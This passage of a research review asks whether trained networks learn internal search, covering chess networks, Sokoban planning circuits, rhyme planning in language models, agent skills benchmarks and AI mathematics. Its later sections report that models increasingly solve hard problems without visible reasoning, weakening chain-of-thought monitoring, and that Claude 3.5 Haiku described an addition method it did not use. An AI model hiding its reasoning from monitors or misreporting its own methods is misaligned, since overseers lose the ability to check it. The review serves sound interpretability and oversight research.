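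Against opponents on Lichess, however, it was rated about the same in ordinary chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns. If so, shuffling the pieces deprived both sides of inherited knowledge.

The network did much worse at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It finished last in the tournament and reached a rating of only 1178 on Lichess. But it won 76 of its 250 tournament games as Black, although its training had never rewarded capturing every pawn. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the habit still helped in Horde.

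These results suggest that the network learned many reusable parts of chess but could not freely combine them into a plan for a new game. The results may not apply equally to stronger networks, since this one's Lichess rating of 1550 is only average. The study also did not examine the network's internals for look-ahead.

### What remains of the 2019 conjecture

Hubinger and colleagues did not specify how well a network would have to play before their conjecture applied. If master level is enough, the evidence supports part of the conjecture. Leela's network was not given a search procedure, yet it learned to represent future moves and use them to choose the current one. In some positions it also apparently weighs two lines. But it also relies on heuristics, misses some immediate checkmates and sometimes overrides correct look-ahead. The experiments do not show that it needs something like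 a full tree search to play at its level.

None of these networks has matched the programs that search, so none plays well by that standard. The gap may exist because a network can carry out only a small number of successive steps in one pass. Ruoss and colleagues found that, with the number of parameters held roughly constant, puzzle accuracy rose from 40.5% with four layers to 79.5% with eight, but levelled off at about 16. More layers allow more steps of look-ahead, but they also help networks in other ways, and two layers did better than four, so the experiment does not settle what the extra layers were doing.

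Ruoss and colleagues' result doesn't show that a network can gain skill from a search program's output without searching itself, because the lack of a tree search around the network is no evidence about what happens within it. Jenner and colleagues note that the network they studied is similar in design and strength, so the network of Ruoss and colleagues may also have learned to look ahead or search. Neither network was trained on the lines of play that produced its training data. Even so, at least one of them came to represent such lines, probably because doing so helped it predict what a search would find.

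## Sokoban networks trained by reward without examples to copy

The chess networks may have learned to look ahead because they were imitating a program that searches. A network trained by reward, without example solutions to copy, is a cleaner test of the argument for internal search. Researchers have studied such networks most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

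### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In the usual research version of Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 8 by 8 squares, some of them walls, and has about 120 moves to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A less obvious mistake is to push a box onto a target at the entrance to a corridor when another box and target lie at the far end, because the player can then no longer get past the first box.

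Sokoban meets several of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour internal search. The median solution is 30 moves long, and a wrong early move can make a level unsolvable. A program generates the levels at random, so the solution to one level is of little use in the next. Variety alone doesn't always require search, as gnome sort showed. But Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists don't expect any method to solve every level quickly as the boards grow.

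The network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move. The points for single boxes make the reward less sparse, but they also reward the corridor mistake.

### A network that does better when it waits

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels by reward alone. They gave it no solutions to copy and no program for predicting the effects of its moves, and they ran no tree search around it. The network is recurrent, so it carries its internal state from one move to the next. It runs its three layers three times before each move. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square.

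After a billion moves of training, the network solved 99% of levels outside its training set. Two networks with structures designed for planning solved 84% and 56%. But a plain convolutional network, which has no memory, solved 92%. Most ordinary levels may therefore not need much planning, which makes a high success rate weak evidence of search.

When the researchers made the trained network stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. This is a better clue because waiting gave the network more computation but no new information. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped memory, did not improve.

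Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network of the same design also takes extra time to compute without being made to. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When the researchers made it wait six moves first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that lost less reward for standing still than for walking, and these versions replaced many of the circles with waiting. Training had evidently favoured stalling while the network worked out what to do.

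### Reading the plan and changing it

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, which doesn't show what the network computes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes, as Jenner and colleagues did in chess, to study the inside of a similar network that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square and, if so, from which side.

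Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. It had 160 parameters, so it was too simple to solve the puzzle itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Using similar probes, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted box movements 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy.

To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box can take a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network chooses the short option. The researchers changed its activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to place an arrow at the start of the long route, pointing along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level using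 the long route.

| What the researchers redirected | Success rate, by layer | Success rate with random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This method could also improve the network's play. In 200 versions of the corridor trap, the network solved none by default but solved the vast majority when it had time to wait before moving. Adding a single arrow marking the player's future step into the corridor often let it succeed without waiting. The network had failed because its plan was unfinished when it made its first move.

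The network needed to wait longer when corridors were longer. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra time for corridors two squares long, two moves' worth for corridors of ten squares, and three for corridors of 14. One would expect this if the plan grows back from the far end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

Bush and colleagues also watched the plans change during the first few moves. In one level, the network initially planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box. It then switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then found another target for one of them. When the researchers built a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it, but it sometimes kept to the old route when they removed a wall to open a shortcut.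 These examples were selected from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the network revises a plan in ordinary play.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the procedure in the network's parameters. The network's three layers together store 96 numbers for each square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across every square, so it forms a map of the board. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will be pushed right.

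They tested this by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 plan channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

Some plan channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square.

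The network extends routes using kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. If a box is to move right from one square, a forward kernel raises the "right" value of the next square. A backward kernel works back from the target, raising the value of the square the box would have to come from. Other kernels add turns, but they are weaker, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.

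One of the levels in the paper has a box above and to the left of its target. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally good. The network handles the level as follows:

1. Kernels that read the picture of the board mark a few squares next to the box and the target. By the second of the three runs before the first move, both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" have similar values on the box's square.
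2. The forward and backward kernels lengthen both routes, and the turning kernels supply the corners. Negative values at the target and at obstacles stop the routes from running too far.
3. On the box's square, "down" and "right" each reduce the other's value. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly, so it gains the advantage and suppresses "right". This settles the choice by the last run before the second move.
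4. The extension kernels stabilize the chosen route, down and then right.
5. Other channels translate the box's route into steps for the player, who has to stand above the box to push it down. A final group of channels picks out the step for the square the player is on now.

When the researchers removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. The choice between routes therefore depends on this suppression.

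The same kernels let the network abandon a route that leads nowhere. In a larger level, a route growing backwards from the target reached a junction where it could continue up or turn left. It went up because the straight kernels are stronger, then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The second wall produced a negative value, which the kernels passed back along the route as they had passed the positive values forward. The upward route weakened until the left turn at the junction became active, and this new route joined the one growing from the box.

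To test whether the negative values were responsible, the researchers made those at the second wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases for channels that hold later moves, but in only 49% for channels that hold the next few moves. The second figure is probably lower because negative values in those channels also help the network choose between directions.

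### Whether this counts as search

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had found no number inside it that represented how good each plan was, and the benefit of waiting did not depend on how many positions the search algorithm A* had to examine to solve a level.

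The 2025 results are better evidence because they show the network choosing between routes. It represents two candidates at once, and the one with stronger activations suppresses the other before the player commits to either. This is internal search on a small scale, over only a few routes for a single box. Vendrov would probably not call it very search-like. He could also point out that the procedure consists of simple local rules, such as "keep going straight unless something is in the way", but together these rules produce alternatives and choose between them, which separate heuristics would not do.

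The network compares routes crudely. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because that route had stronger activations when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. Normally a short route is completed first, so the network tends to prefer short routes without measuring their length. Its training reward, by contrast, depended directly on the number of moves.

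The 2025 paper describes the network as a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ harmlessly from its reward. The description fits the network's search better than its objective. Hubinger and colleagues required a mesa-optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, but in this network the same activations both store a route and determine how strongly it competes. The kernels that start routes at boxes and targets and stop them at walls build in the preference for getting boxes to targets. The network has no separate goal that someone could replace with another, such as gathering the boxes in the middle of the board. Changing which squares attract routes might redirect the network, but it could still plan only routes for boxes.

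The network does pursue this narrow aim in some very unfamiliar situations. When Bush and colleagues showed it levels with no player to push the boxes, it still planned routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels, the plan later disappeared, and the researchers could not explain why.

### What training and design contributed

This case supports the argument for internal search more directly than the chess networks do. The Sokoban network inherited no solutions, yet training produced a procedure that builds, rejects and compares routes. The competition between directions appeared about 19 million moves into training, less than 1% of the two billion total. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the result was not specific to one training run.

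Varied levels may also have helped training find a good procedure. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on 900,000 did. The researchers suspect that a large collection provides a natural progression from easy levels to harder ones. Hubinger and colleagues thought training might lack a gradual path to a search algorithm, and such a progression would provide one.

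The researchers' design helped too. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends on the squares around it, and the network has a board-shaped memory and applies the same kernels everywhere. Running repeatedly gives it time to extend routes. Repetition may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of similar planning in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence, where the plan improved from one block to the next. They also had preliminary results from a small version of Pac-Man. But the network without recurrence still kept the layout of the board, and Pac-Man is also played on a grid. These experiments provide little evidence about whether a network would develop a planner for tasks that have no map.

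Even within Sokoban, the planner can lose track of a route because it is long. An ordinary search program would not, though it might need far more time on a larger board. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however long it waited. The later study found that the values marking a route fade as the route gets longer. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 extended the limit to 25 by 25.

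A larger version of the 2019 learned planner solved 80% of the hardest standard levels in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small network solved 94% of them but took ten hours.

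## Language models trained on human writing

The Sokoban networks had no solutions to copy, whereas language models start by training on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. In this stage, called pretraining, a model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Gradient descent then raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. Developers usually train the model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers.

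Much of this writing records the results of people's searches. A textbook proof gives the argument that worked and leaves out the months mathematicians spent on failed attempts. Widely used code includes fixes prompted by years of bug reports. A model that learns to predict such texts may therefore gain competence from an outer search by many people over generations, much as the chess networks learned from Stockfish's estimates without seeing the lines of play behind them. Some texts also show people trying and rejecting ideas, so a model may also learn ways of searching, as the chess teacher's pupils did.

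### Models as cultural technologies

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that language models should be treated as cultural technologies rather than intelligent agents because, like writing, print and libraries, they help people use what others have found out. They distinguished imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Imitation allows modest generalization, such as inferring from a short ladder that reaches one shelf that a taller ladder will reach a higher one.

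To see whether models could innovate, researchers gave children, adults and five language models problems in which the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a teapot with a round bottom, a stove, and a ruler, which people associate with compasses. In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

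| Participants | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random choices would be right a third of the time. The weakest model, text-davinci-003, did far worse than that on the problems, so it must have favoured the wrong objects, presumably because of the same associations that helped it in the other task. GPT-4 was 20 percentage points behind the adults but only nine behind the children. With just 42 children and standard errors of three to four points, the smaller gap could be partly due to chance.

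In related experiments, children played with a machine that lights up when someone puts the right block, or combination of blocks, on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. Language models given a written description of the children's trials did not work it out, though they could not run trials of their own. Some models cited the researchers' earlier articles about the machine as the source of their answers.

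These results are out of date. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so the 2023 paper's conclusion that they "are not innovators themselves" no longer holds. The paper's account of where the models' knowledge comes from doesn't depend on that conclusion, and later writers have developed that account.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare the models with markets, bureaucracies and libraries. A price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, and a shopper can act on it without understanding how the goods were made. A language model similarly condenses a huge body of writing into a form that people can use and rework. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

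In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", and that only the training procedure uses optimizers, to adjust the models' parameters. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, their claim is that there is a base optimizer but no mesa-optimizer. They add that models tend to become less coherent as they reason for longer. That is some evidence against a stable objective, but a system could compare alternatives and still rank them inconsistently.

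Shalizi had put the view more bluntly in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), where he denied that the models are reasoning or planning systems at all. He borrowed a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who contrasted the intelligence of an individual with intellect, which a community stores and passes on. For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet learn it without difficulty. Shalizi thinks language models likewise supply "stored and accumulated intellect" rather than creative intelligence.

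This describes well what a model inherits, but it covers much less of what the model computes. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that a model's internal representations are often obscure. Shalizi also says that the argument he and his co-authors make doesn't depend on the details of the models' "innards", but whether a system plans is one of those details. Leela's chess network, for example, learned to look ahead from only the moves a tree search favored. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly objects that people are also predictors at one level of description, since their brains predict what they will sense next, and that this leaves open how they think.

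### What prediction can demand

In 2023, many people argued that a model trained to imitate human text would have no reason to become more capable than the people who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, because texts often give an answer without the work behind it, and sometimes the writer had an easier way of finding it.

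One of his examples is a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that produce it. A writer who starts by picking 53 and 71 needs only one multiplication to write "3763 = 53 × 71". A model that has seen only "3763 =" has to find the 53. If it tried dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, it would succeed on the sixteenth attempt. If the writer had put the factors first, the model would only have had to multiply.

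The training score shows how much a model gains by doing this work. A model that gives the correct token probability p has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. Suppose every line in the list multiplies two different two-digit primes, with the smaller one first, and each prime is a single token.

| What the model does | Probability it gives to 53 | Loss in bits |
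|---|---|---|
| Treats all 21 two-digit primes as equally likely | 1/21 | 4.4 |
| Uses the size of the product to narrow them down to six | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| Identifies the factor | 1 | 0 |

The middle row uses a simple heuristic. The larger prime is at most 97, so the smaller one must be at least 39, and it cannot exceed the square root of 3763, which is about 61. That leaves 41, 43, 47, 53, 59 and 61. Training still rewards the model for doing better than this, but the model could do so without searching, by memorizing all 210 possible products.

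With ten-digit primes, the writer still needs only one multiplication. Finding the smaller factor by trial division could take more than 400 million attempts, and a table of all the products would need about 80 quadrillion entries. Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers. The example shows only that predicting a text can require more ability than its writer has.

Predicting more ordinary texts is similarly demanding. To predict the numbers in a scientific paper's results section, a model would need to anticipate what the experiment found. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token, even though the writer may have spent days on the passage. Even predicting a person's mistakes requires information about which mistakes that person is likely to make.

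In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one critic replied that what the loss would reward "in principle tells you very little about what the system will do". The same critic disputed the claim that a GPT's task is harder than being human, arguing that human brains also predict what the senses will report, and that doing so perfectly would be just as difficult. Another commenter saw no reason to expect any model of realistic size to become extremely good at prediction. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant to refute only the argument that imitation keeps a model from exceeding the people it imitates.

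He refutes that argument. Training can keep rewarding better computation after a model writes as well as a person does. But the factoring example also shows why a low loss is poor evidence of search, since a model may achieve it with heuristics or memorized answers. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which method it uses, as they did with the chess and Sokoban networks.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

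Rhyming poetry is a convenient test of planning because a poet can either choose a line's last word in advance and make the earlier words lead up to it, or write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Anthropic, which makes the model, published the study.

The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from components called features, many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. They traced how features in the copy affected one another, then tested these findings by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

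Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The sound of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" by the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then helped produce words leading up to the rhyme, such as the "like" that introduces a comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead.

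They also took 25 other poems and activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the word they had chosen. After a first line about moonlight, activating "green" produced a line about a meadow instead of one about a peaceful night. In the carrot poem, changing the features affected the last word only when they were changed at the line break.

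The model therefore had two candidate words before it began the line, and its choice between them shaped what it wrote. This resembles the Sokoban network's choice between two routes, and it is at least a small part of what internal search requires. It is less clear why the model chose "rabbit". It may have compared how well each word would fit, or "rabbit" may simply have had a stronger association from the start because of the carrot. The researchers did not show that the model worked out two possible lines and compared them.

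They also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

The same study contains a good example of skill without search. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the sum along one pathway, as somewhere near 92, and works out the last digit along another. The second pathway uses a memorized fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together the pathways give 95, and the model does not need to compare candidate plans at any point.

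When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do. It had evidently learned this explanation from human writing, separately from its own way of adding. The Hadza bow makers may have been unable to explain some of what they could do, whereas the model gave an explanation of a method it had not used.

The model also uses its memorized facts flexibly. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it worked out a journal's year of publication from the volume number. Such a heuristic can be useful in situations that seem unrelated, which is another reason to doubt that a varied environment always requires search.

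### Do other language models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test for planning. They say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or idea that causes the model both to produce that word or idea later (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that prepares for it (backward planning).

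A probe that can predict a model's later outputs is not enough to show that the model is searching internally. If a model is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the next several numbers, even though the model only has to add 2 each time.

Hanna and Ameisen tested open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

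In the models that got such cases right, features for words like "accountant" were active before the article. Switching these features off made the models less likely to write "an". Making them five times as strong helped the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models in cases they had got wrong. This is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but only one word ahead, and it doesn't require the model to weigh "accountant" against another profession.

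The Qwen models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, mostly by following a routine. It began the second line with little planning. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound it had to match.

The researchers then changed the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line. The larger models often switched to the new rhyme, so the stored sound affected the last word. But the rest of the line didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original line had. The models showed forward planning, with little sign of backward planning. In a few couplets, though, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

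*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) also found differences between models, in this case from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

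By contrast, Maar and colleagues (2026) found in *What's the plan?* that they could change the rhyme in many models by adding a signal to the activations. The results may be compatible, since a model can respond to a strong added signal even if it doesn't normally store its plan there. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It was active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the next rhyme is still to come, but not after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not specific to the first line break.

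Size may explain part of the difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen models, since planning increased with size within the Qwen family. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn because a model needs a separate way of preparing for each kind of goal. For example, the mechanism that chooses between "a" and "an" doesn't help with rhymes. A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has run out of simpler ways to reduce its loss.

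Pretraining may also do little to encourage planning. The model predicts each word from the human author's preceding text, not from its own output. Suppose it fails to anticipate "accountant" and gives "an" a low probability. This increases its loss on that word, but it then receives the author's "an" and continues from there, so it never has to finish a sentence that it has started badly.

This qualifies Yudkowsky's argument. A human author may have planned a whole paragraph, but each word reveals a little more of the plan, so the model can often infer the plan as it goes instead of working it out in advance. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own words and its earlier choices affect the outcome. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so results from pretraining alone may understate how much a finished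 model plans.

### Hard problems without written working

Writing a couplet requires little planning compared with solving a difficult mathematical problem. Models often solve such problems by writing out a search, which readers can follow. If a model solves one and writes only the answer, any work it does must happen inside the network.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without visible reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models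 tested earlier was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing out its reasoning closely tracks improvements in pretraining. A model that predicts human text better also tends to do more without written working. This is what one would expect if Yudkowsky is right that prediction rewards a model for supplying work that the text leaves out, but also if better pretraining gives a model more of the methods and results people have already found.

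A simple counting problem shows why success alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. A student who has never been asked how many ways dominoes can cover a 2-by-10 board might try several approaches before noticing that the answers for shorter boards are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, where each number from the third onward is the sum of the two before it. Continuing the sequence gives 89 for the 2-by-10 board.

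A model could get 89 in at least three ways:

- It could recognize the problem and recall the answer.
- It could recognize the rule and carry out the additions in successive layers, which takes several steps but involves no alternatives.
- It could search internally among several approaches.

If a student takes 40 minutes to solve a problem, some of that time goes to looking for an approach. A model that has inherited the approach can skip that part, so it may need far less than 40 minutes' worth of search. A model is less likely to solve an unfamiliar problem by simple recall, but it may still solve it by combining familiar methods, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it uses the same addition facts in astronomy and in citations.

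Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of a language model reasoning in several steps without apparent search. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. The first step led directly to the second. A longer chain of this kind could solve quite hard problems without comparing plans.

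To show that a model compares alternatives internally, researchers would need to find those alternatives inside the model and show that disturbing the comparison changes the answer. Current methods often can't do this. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where the method worked. Their approximate copy of the model also reuses the original's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why the model moves information from one place to another. If a model compared alternatives partly by changing where it directs its attention, the method could miss the comparison.

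Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to explain completely. His team at Anthropic was turning from full explanations of neural networks towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

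Failing to find search in a large language model is weak evidence that the model doesn't search. In Sokoban, researchers knew that a plan would be a route across the board, so they could test each square for it. But nobody knows what a half-considered approach to a mathematical problem looks like in a model's activations.

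## Language models on long tasks, with and without a known method

On a long task, a language model writes notes, runs programs and responds to the results, so some of its search may be recorded outside its activations. In 2026, people gave language models long tasks for which specialists already had a method they could hand over, as well as tasks for which no known method worked. The latter included some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

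### Handing over a procedure

To work on a long task, a language model needs a surrounding program, called a harness, that lets it run commands, read the results and continue. Developers call the combination an agent. Many also give their agents "skills", folders of written instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts or worked examples. A skill gives the agent an inherited technique to follow without changing the model's parameters.

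In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. They estimated that a human specialist without AI would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and more than four hours for another 28. Each agent tried every task three times without skills and three times with a relevant set, and a program checked the results. Contributors took the skills from public collections or their own experience, and reviewers rejected any skill that gave away the answer to the task.

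Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

One task was to use US government streamflow records to find the river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill named the distribution that government hydrologists use as standard and gave the commands for fitting it, which raised the success rate to 68.5%. The agents no longer had to look for a method, because hydrologists had already compared the options.

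The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and related optimization problems, at 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that models gain less in fields that pretraining already covers well. If so, even the agents without skills had inherited some procedures from human writing, and the experiment measured the value of adding one more.

An inherited procedure can also displace a better one. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills, sometimes because they followed a needlessly heavy procedure or passed over a stronger approach of their own. The partial theories in the Lille wheel experiment similarly limited what participants tried.

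The 16.6-point average gain is probably larger than agents would get in ordinary use. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks where skills made no measurable difference. They also chose skills from the top quarter by quality. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) argues more broadly that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from agents with no memory of earlier work and a skill hand-picked for the task. In ordinary use, an agent has to choose from whatever skills are installed.

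The success rates don't measure how much the agents still searched. An agent following a skill may try several ways of getting a script to run, which would be written or outer search, or it may just carry out the steps. Any internal search would be invisible in either case.

### Procedures the models wrote for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, the model examined the task and wrote instructions for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those instructions.

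| Agent | No skills | Skills from people | Skills the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Still, the records of individual runs don't support the general conclusion that models can use know-how but can't produce it.

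In ten of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the second session never opened the skills, so those runs can't be used to judge whether the skills were any good. Part of the 11-point drop also remains unexplained, because an agent that ignores the skills folder should do about as well as an agent without one.

In Claude Code, the two sessions shared a single run, so writing the skill could use up the time for the task. On one task, the model produced a correct file during the first session but followed the instruction not to solve the task, and the run ended before the model delivered anything.

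Flawed content in the model's skills also hurt performance somewhat. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the skill people supplied included a cross-check. The model's version omitted it and used a range of plausible values too wide to exclude an implausible result.

The models wrote these procedures without seeing how well they worked in the next session. By contrast, people have used Hadza bows and hydrologists' formulas for a long time and could drop the versions that failed. Researchers are now trying to give skills a similar history through outer search. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), for example, tests a method for evolving skills automatically on 87 SkillsBench tasks.

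### Four thousand open problems

Problems in research mathematics often have no known method to give a model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt.

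The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Trying 4,000 problems is a search for ones the model can solve, which is different from searching for the solution to any one of them. The model could have succeeded by applying known methods to problems where nobody had tried them. A mathematician knows the methods of a few fields well, whereas the model's training covered nearly all fields. Among so many problems, there were probably some that the model could solve with a method from another field without much search.

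A model given a single prompt gets no step-by-step human guidance, but its answer can still come from search. The model can write for hours and abandon many approaches, or a program running the model can start several attempts and keep the best. The totals for the October release don't show which of these happened.

OpenAI had given a few more details about a smaller release in the summer. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, an average of about $200 per problem. At $50 per million tokens, for example, $200 would buy four million tokens. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. A model that writes this much has plenty of room for written search, although a long calculation that considers no alternatives could also use many tokens.

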